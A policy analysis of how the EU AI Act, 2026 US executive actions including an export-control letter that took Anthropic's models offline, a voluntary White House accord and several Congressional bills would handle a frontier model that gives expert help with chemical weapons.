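Companies can object that six steps of assessment and reporting will delay useful models. The burden depends partly on what they already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's measures with existing industry practice. Many of the measures resemble the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Smaller companies can give less detail, and a company can avoid repeating much of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

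The burden would be harder to defend if hundreds of models crossed the threshold, because most would be much less capable than the best. Raising the threshold would help, but it could exempt a small, efficient model with unusual skill in biology. The Commission can designate such models, which offers some protection if it learns about them in time.

A more serious concern is that the standards are vague. The code relies heavily on words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", and a fine of 3 per cent of turnover is a heavy penalty for misjudging them. Two companies with the same test results could set different thresholds and both claim to comply. In the code's defence, detailed rules would soon be out of date, and some of its requirements are already specific enough to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example,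 compared eight developers' testing methods with the code's standard.

But the code should be more precise about weapons. Instead of leaving companies to decide how much uplift is too much, the AI Office could set numerical limits for novices and for people with some training, and revise them as evidence accumulates. Companies would still choose how to test their models against those limits.

### Who does the testing?

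Developers still produce most of the evidence on which the AI Office relies. CSIS notes that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations. The code does call for independent external evaluators, but according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, a signatory can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already met the code's requirements, or if the signatory cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal for CBRN weapons because few people have both the expertise and the security clearances.

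The AI Office is working to improve the quality of these evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a plan to score them on their expertise and independence from the developer. The Office can also test a model itself. These powers go well beyond Illinois's annual audit, but they will deter weak testing only if the Office uses them often enough for companies to expect it.

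### Models that Europe cannot reach

The Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Lawyers have used this exclusion to argue that the summer's hacking incidents fall outside the Act, because they happened during testing. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broader reading, under which a model intended for Europe must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement begins only at launch. The courts have not decided which reading is correct.

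In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. A European Commission spokesperson promised to secure access "if needed" once the enforcement powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the legal basis for demanding access is much weaker if a company never offers a model in Europe, even though someone elsewhere could still use that model to plan an attack on a European city.

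European rules can still affect models sold abroad. A company that wants to sell the same model in Europe and America has to do the European assessment, and anything it does in training to reduce dangerous abilities carries over to every market. Filters and account checks may not carry over, since a company can apply them in some regions and not others. The Act therefore gives the most protection against models that developers want to sell worldwide, and little against models that a company uses only internally or sells only outside Europe.

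### The chemical-weapons finding under EU law

The hypothetical company from the discussion of SB 53 has a model that gives novices expert-level help in planning a chemical attack. Training the model took far more than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. If the company wants to sell the model in Europe, Article 55 requires it to mitigate that risk, regardless of what its own framework requires. If the company has signed the code, it must also hold the model back until it can justify calling the remaining risk acceptable.

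The AI Office would learn of the finding from the company's report, probably on the day of release or soon after. An employee might tell it sooner through its whistleblower channel. The company does not have to report the finding as a serious incident, because nobody has been harmed.

If the company released the model without fixing the problem, the AI Office could order it to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and the Commission could fine it up to $60 million on revenue of $2 billion. The Commission could also fine it for hiding the test results. These measures would probably come after the release, and a recall would do little if the company had published the weights. The company could also keep the model out of Europe, and then it might have no obligations to the AI Office.

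## The White House in 2026: a voluntary accord and an export-control order

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. In 2026 the Trump administration relied instead on an executive order inviting developers to share models before release, an export-control letter that took two models offline worldwide, and an accord in which six companies promised outside audits. Only the letter had legal force against a developer. Neither the letter nor the executive order was about chemical or biological weapons.

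### An invitation to share models early

President Trump had planned to sign the executive order in May. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly told him the industry was worried that a "voluntary" review could become a licensing system. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

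He signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the government review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause disclaiming any mandate, according to Just Security, another legal publication.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the final text of the order. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order.

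The tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order never mentions biological or chemical weapons. A model could give novices expert-level help with a chemical attack and still fall outside the scheme if it was poor at hacking. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as a measure for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI.

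### How an export rule stopped a domestic release

Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had withdrawn both from all customers, including Americans (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

US export rules cover technology as well as physical goods. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had previously used such letters to block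 sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it could comply only by blocking access for everyone.

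The letter therefore stopped domestic use only as a side effect. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept access to both models. Relying on nationality is a serious weakness in a tool against weapons misuse, because an attacker may well be a citizen. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

It is doubtful whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using a model over the internet never sees its weights or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.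 But the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can likewise reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory that would suit weapons assistance better. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. Because the user receives the answer, the government would not have to show that access alone is an export. A control on answers would, however, raise free-speech questions. The letter restricted the models themselves instead of using this theory.

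### Notice, appeal and return

The letter arrived without formal warning, although Sacks says Anthropic had already refused the administration's request to fix a weakness or withdraw the model. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

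A company in this position can apply for a licence, or appeal within the Commerce Department to the head of BIS. For Anthropic, an appeal would have meant asking the head of BIS to overrule his own superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter. Going to court is harder than usual because the act exempts most BIS decisions from the statute under which judges normally review federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export.

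Other parts of the government did little to check the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, asked the department how it evaluated models and what distinguished these two from others, neither of which a developer could have learned from published rules.

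Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls on its models. Its senior technical staff met officials on 15 June, and Commerce later authorised release to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, after the company added safeguards, Lutnick lifted the controls, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Although the dispute lasted less than three weeks, which is quick for a licensing decision, that is a very long time for a business to have its main product offline.

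### The grounds were espionage and hacking

Lutnick's letter referred to a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The regulation cited in the letter concerns the same risk. But the Harvard essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a defined set of countries justified excluding every foreign national.

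Sacks was more specific in public. He said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards, and that the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the partner had found a narrow weakness exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

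Both sides were arguing about hacking, and the government's stated grounds for taking Mythos 5 offline did not include help with biological or chemical weapons. The export regulations have a separate section on those weapons that also allows "is informed" letters. Commerce would have had some basis for using it, since Anthropic was already treating Mythos 5 as if it had passed the CB-1 threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Lutnick's statement lifting the controls referred to "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

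### Licensing without a licence law

OpenAI limited a release under pressure from the administration, without receiving a comparable order. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company objected to making such vetting "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE.

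On the same day, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argued that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system for frontier models, and cited both companies' experiences as proof. By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was calling the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Conner's October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), also describes it as de facto licensing.

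The description is fair. Formally, a developer can refuse early access and release its model the next day. After 12 June, however, every developer knew that the Commerce Department might take such a model offline within hours, and that defying it could lead to prison. A company with billions of dollars at stake will usually prefer to ask first. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. But courts have no formal decision to block when a company delays a release "voluntarily".

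Under an ordinary licensing law, companies would know what to submit, what standard applies, when to expect an answer and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Five weeks later, Conner found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could affect weapons testing, because the UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

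### What the six companies promised

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document has four points, and its main promises are internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

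On 3 December, the White House said the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord mostly covers how companies supervise themselves, with less on which dangers they must look for. Its controls are supposed to "monitor the capabilities" of models, which could include testing for CBRN uplift, but much depends on the January standards. If the standards name the four weapons categories and require measured results, signatories will have a shared minimum that their own frameworks lack. A company could concentrate on hacking and still claim to comply if the standards require only suitable monitoring.

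Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. Duball's headline quotes the phrase "morally binding", and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirms that the pact creates no legally binding rules. Under California's SB 53, however, a large developer would have to keep its audit promise if it wrote that promise into its published safety framework.

The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the unanswered question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but they are right about the incentive. A developer that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient firm if no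 rules limit who may do it. Weapons testing makes the problem worse, because a firm that is good at checking computer security may employ nobody who can judge a chemistry trial. The Illinois law at least bars financial ties between auditor and developer and requires auditors to have relevant expertise.

### Promises without penalties, compulsion without standards

Critics say companies commit to too little under the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that biosecurity needs both voluntary safeguards and clear triggers for action chosen before a crisis.

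Critics of the export order say it left too much to officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem.

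| | June executive order | Letter to Anthropic | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Hacking ability | Foreign access to two models | Company controls, audits and board oversight |
| What the developer must do | Nothing, though it may offer access | Get a licence before giving foreigners access | Keep a promise that has no legal force |
| Standard for judging a model | Classified | None published | Control standards due in January 2027 |
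| Legal penalty | None | Civil and criminal | None |

Panjabi's proposal would address both complaints. If a published rule set the test result that requires a developer to hold a model back, companies could not ignore the result, and officials could not easily invent a different test for a company they disliked.

That second danger is real, though the evidence in this case is mixed. Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration for months over military use of its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer suspects that the order was meant to hurt the company. But OpenAI faced similar pressure two weeks later, and Commerce relented once Anthropic had added safeguards. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have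 treated another developer the same way.

Arbitrary power may also discourage companies from disclosing problems. A developer that shows officials an alarming result from a weapons trial could give them grounds to shut the model down, with no assurance that they will allow it back after a fix. The developer might tell them less or run fewer trials. A rule that guaranteed a quick review and a right to resume after repairs would make disclosure less risky.

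### Speed, secrecy and flexibility

The administration has a reasonable case for acting quickly. A letter can stop access to a dangerous model in an afternoon, while a new regulation may take months. Under the EU's code, the authorities might not receive the full test results until three weeks after release. If Sacks's account is correct, officials turned to export controls only after the company refused a direct request.

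Secrecy also has a purpose. If the tests were published, hostile governments would learn which abilities American officials can detect, and developers could train their models to pass them. Companies that hand over unreleased models also want the government to protect their trade secrets, and the executive order provides for that.

The argument for flexibility rests on competition with China and on how fast the technology changes. The parties to a voluntary arrangement can change it as soon as they agree, whereas a bad test written into a statute might stay there for years. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

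These arguments don't fully justify what the administration has done. A need for speed can excuse acting before giving full reasons, but not failing to give any afterwards. The government can keep its tests classified and still publish who decides, how long a review may last, which broad dangers it considers and where developers can appeal. Flexibility for officials also creates uncertainty for developers, who have to plan releases months ahead. The administration campaigned against regulating AI, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

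Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessments found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set the standards and the process, and several bills now before Congress would create emergency powers.

### The chemical-weapons finding under federal tools

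The hypothetical company whose model gives novices expert-level help with a chemical attack has no duty under the June executive order. It may ask the NSA whether its model is covered, but the answer depends on the model's hacking ability. The accord doesn't apply either, because the company never signed it. If it had signed, its auditor and board might learn of the finding, but the company could still legally release the model.

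The Commerce Department could stop the release, at least to foreigners, if it learned of the finding and chose to act. The company would then have to obey or risk prosecution. But no federal rule described here requires the company to tell anyone, so officials would probably depend on an employee, a business partner or a customer to alert them. They would also need to act before the company published the weights, because the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation. Unless the department intervened, the company could sell the model unchanged.

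## Bills in Congress for audits, licences and emergency stops

The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June without a published standard or a hearing. Several bills in Congress would give officials a similar power but set rules for its use. Some would also bar developers from releasing a frontier model until someone outside the company had tested or approved it. None had become law by early December 2026.

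In December 2024, before the current alarm about AI agents, a group of senators including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. It dealt mainly with weapons, whereas the 2026 bills, which followed a summer of hacking incidents, mostly treat weapons as one danger among several.

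### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed of the 2026 bills began in June as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the draft at 269 pages. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

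The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
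| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training let a small company build an equally dangerous model, officials could not move that company into a higher tier. The act would not cover any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

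The framework duty resembles California's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A company could no longer satisfy the law by promising to "consider" safeguards if the department demanded more. The Under Secretary would also receive unredacted copies of reports that companies publish with parts removed. The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois and mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

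For the largest developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge the framework itself. An IVO would be a private body, licensed by the department after it finds that the body is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time on whether the safeguards were adequate, both for models in internal use and for those on sale. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have a further seven to give an opinion on it.

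If an IVO concluded that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Less urgent findings would have much weaker consequences. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for denying access, ignoring a report or giving a misleading reply, but it sets no express penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice and carrying on. The department's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, but the phrase comes from a list of rules about licensing IVOs, so a developer would dispute that it binds developers.

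IVOs would also have mixed incentives. The developer hires the IVO, and so few companies qualify as very large that losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income. However, the department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time. These protections are useful, but the threat of revocation depends on someone discovering the IVO's mistake.

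The first assessment of a company's safeguards might arrive more than two years after enactment. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence, and the first report could take another six months.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would call safeguards adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test could be very lenient. A hypothetical model might bring benefits worth $5 billion a year and have a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, or $100 million if each life is valued at $10 million. The model would pass because its benefits are worth 50 times that.

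A filter costing $5 million a year would halve the risk, saving five expected lives, worth $50 million. Yet the test would not require the filter, because the model already passed without it. A better test would be whether each precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.

The test requires an IVO to consider benefits as well as risks, which is useful because officials who take the blame for disasters but get no credit for new medicines may restrict too much. But a popular general-purpose model will almost always pass, since its benefits are large and visible while the probability of an attack is a guess. Most of the people who bear the risk would also have no say in the decision.

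### When weapons help is "not publicly available"

The bill copies much of California's definition of catastrophic risk, but where California requires "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, the bill requires assistance "that is not publicly available". Suppose a man with one college chemistry course is planning an attack that could kill 200 people. Over three weeks he describes his difficulties to a model, which corrects his mistaken assumptions. Every fact in its answers can be found in a library, and a rival company's chatbot, open to anyone, would have given him much the same coaching.

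The library facts would not count, because the bill keeps California's exclusion for public "information". The coaching should count, because it is tailored to this man's mistakes and "assistance" is a broader word than "information". The bill also covers more than California's SB 53, since even a simple correction would qualify if the man could not have found it elsewhere, whether or not it was expert-level.

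The exclusion for public information, like California's, does not count other foundation models as sources, but the weapons clause lacks that qualification. A developer could argue that coaching from a rival chatbot is "publicly available", and that its own model therefore poses no catastrophic risk. If courts accepted this, the law would cover less each time another model could give the same help. An open-weight release would strengthen the argument permanently.

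A court might reject that reading because it would defeat the act's purpose. Congress could settle the matter by adding the missing qualification to the weapons clause. It could also compare models with the tools available on a fixed date, as OpenAI does in its framework.

### Stopping a model for 45 days, then 90

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce use a two-stage process to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, whatever the developer's size.

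To issue a provisional order, the Secretary needs to make only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days to decide the case and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

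A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The department must publish it, with redactions where necessary. The developer can then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until then, courts can hear only claims that the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence, more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were under export controls in June.

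Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, about 18 per cent of daily revenue for one with annual revenue of $20 billion. Wilful violations would carry up to ten years in prison. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate them.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have stopped the June letter, which cited the danger of foreign military use. A future Secretary could avoid the hearing by citing the same danger.

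For weapons assistance, the most important word in the bill is "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. A model that gives dangerous help arguably presents such a risk from the day of its release, even if nobody is yet planning an attack. On that reading, the Secretary could act on an alarming test result. On a narrower reading, officials would need signs that an attack was near, which they would seldom have because attackers try to stay hidden. Anthropic's October draft would also limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks, so it raises the same problem. Congress should state that test results can be enough to justify action.

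An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but not unconnected people who have already downloaded the weights.

### Would federal law replace state law?

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has divided supporters of these bills more than any safety measure has. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws for three years. Chip Roy, a Republican representative, called preemption a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because it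 displaced so much state law.

The sponsors narrowed the clause before July. Bullock then called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a release archived by Capitol Releases, though he still wanted changes. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, which would weaken a state's argument that "new" spares laws already in force.

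Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so the California and Illinois provisions would probably survive. States could also keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, and their attorneys general could sue for the federal penalties. A more serious problem is that, as written, the ban on state rules would apply from enactment, while large developers would have a year before their federal framework and audit duties began. California could lose the power to enforce its framework duty months before any federal duty replaced it.

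Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter Transformer, reports that the updated bill does not preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

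The revised FRONTIER Act no longer gives companies the single set of rules that made the July bill attractive to them, which may lose it Republican votes. The change is still right for weapons risks, because the July bill would have displaced the three state acts without requiring a developer to hold back a dangerous model. Those acts share most of their definitions, so following all three is a modest burden. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and wanted the government to set the safety standards. Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised act still contains no binding federal standards.

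### Bills that would test or approve models first

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which developers need approval before releasing advanced models and independent verification organisations do the testing. In their view, it would formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least be public, unlike the administration's framework. In September, Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

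The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published as a discussion draft in early December, would have government evaluators test models before a company deployed them, even internally. The evaluators could then learn of a dangerous ability before any customer had access to it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. The draft also contains a liability clause.

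Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and Maloy's support makes it the only one with formal backing from both parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though emergency powers would apply almost at once. Eighteen months is longer than the time between the release of GPT-5 and December 2026.

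Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), in September 2025. It would move faster, giving the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A system could not enter interstate commerce until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department is a sensible choice for weapons testing because it runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff already work with classified material.

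The stated purpose of the programme in S. 2938, US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress the data it needs for later oversight. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis, explains that the department would send Congress a plan for permanent rules within 360 days. Under the US Senate text, that plan must examine models' potential for weaponisation and recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results.

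The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December, cites chemical and biological weapons among its reasons. It would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. A ban avoids arguments over whether safeguards are adequate, but its effect depends on how "most dangerous" is defined. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, concentrates on limiting when the government may intervene.

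| Proposal | Who judges the model | Rule before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Release allowed unless officials intervene | July version introduced in the House; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private organisations | Approval required | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
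| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Must meet federal standards; Commerce can block release | Discussion draft |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Must meet the programme's safety criteria | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers | Testing required; the most dangerous systems banned | Published by the Future of Life Institute on 4 December |

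### The prospects of passage

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills past the committee process. Fast-tracking a bill normally needs unanimous consent, so a single objection is enough to stop it. A blocked bill can still go through committee.

Other senators were negotiating a broader draft that month, which would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By October, John Thune, the Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly discussing a bill but were still far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Under a separate Senate measure, the Federal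 Trade Commission would enforce disclosure duties (Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a package that includes safety testing before release, and Representatives Lieu and Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the policy podcast The Framework (2026). *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence.

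These bills have little time left to pass. Any that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help Schiff and Trahan, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, weeks before he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies.

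### Is approval before release worth the cost?

The case for licensing is strongest when harm is irreversible. A six-monthly report or an annual audit may come after an attack, or after thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights. Even an emergency order works only if an official learns of the danger in time. Licensing requires the developer to bring the evidence to officials while they can still prevent the release.

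Requiring approval would delay models, including for people who would use them to design medicines or find security flaws. Congress could limit the delay with a deadline, but it would have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let an untested model through whenever the agency was short of staff, while automatic refusal would punish companies for the agency's slowness. A sensible compromise is to approve by default any model that passes a short screening test, and reserve full review for models that show signs of giving serious help with weapons. The June executive order set 30 days for its voluntary review, which suggests that about a month is politically achievable.

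The worry that testing costs protect incumbents applies to licences too, but it is less serious for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford a weapons evaluation. The worry would grow if Congress lowered the threshold to cover more efficient models. Incumbents could also lobby over the standards, and officials might favour a company they like. However, a licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to detect than it was in June.

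Weak measurement is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that nobody has yet developed, so those methods must come before the framework's obligations can be met. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, treats the same gap as a reason to license private verifiers now. Steady demand would attract money and talent to a field sustained by a few small organisations, such as METR, which rely on whatever access companies grant them.

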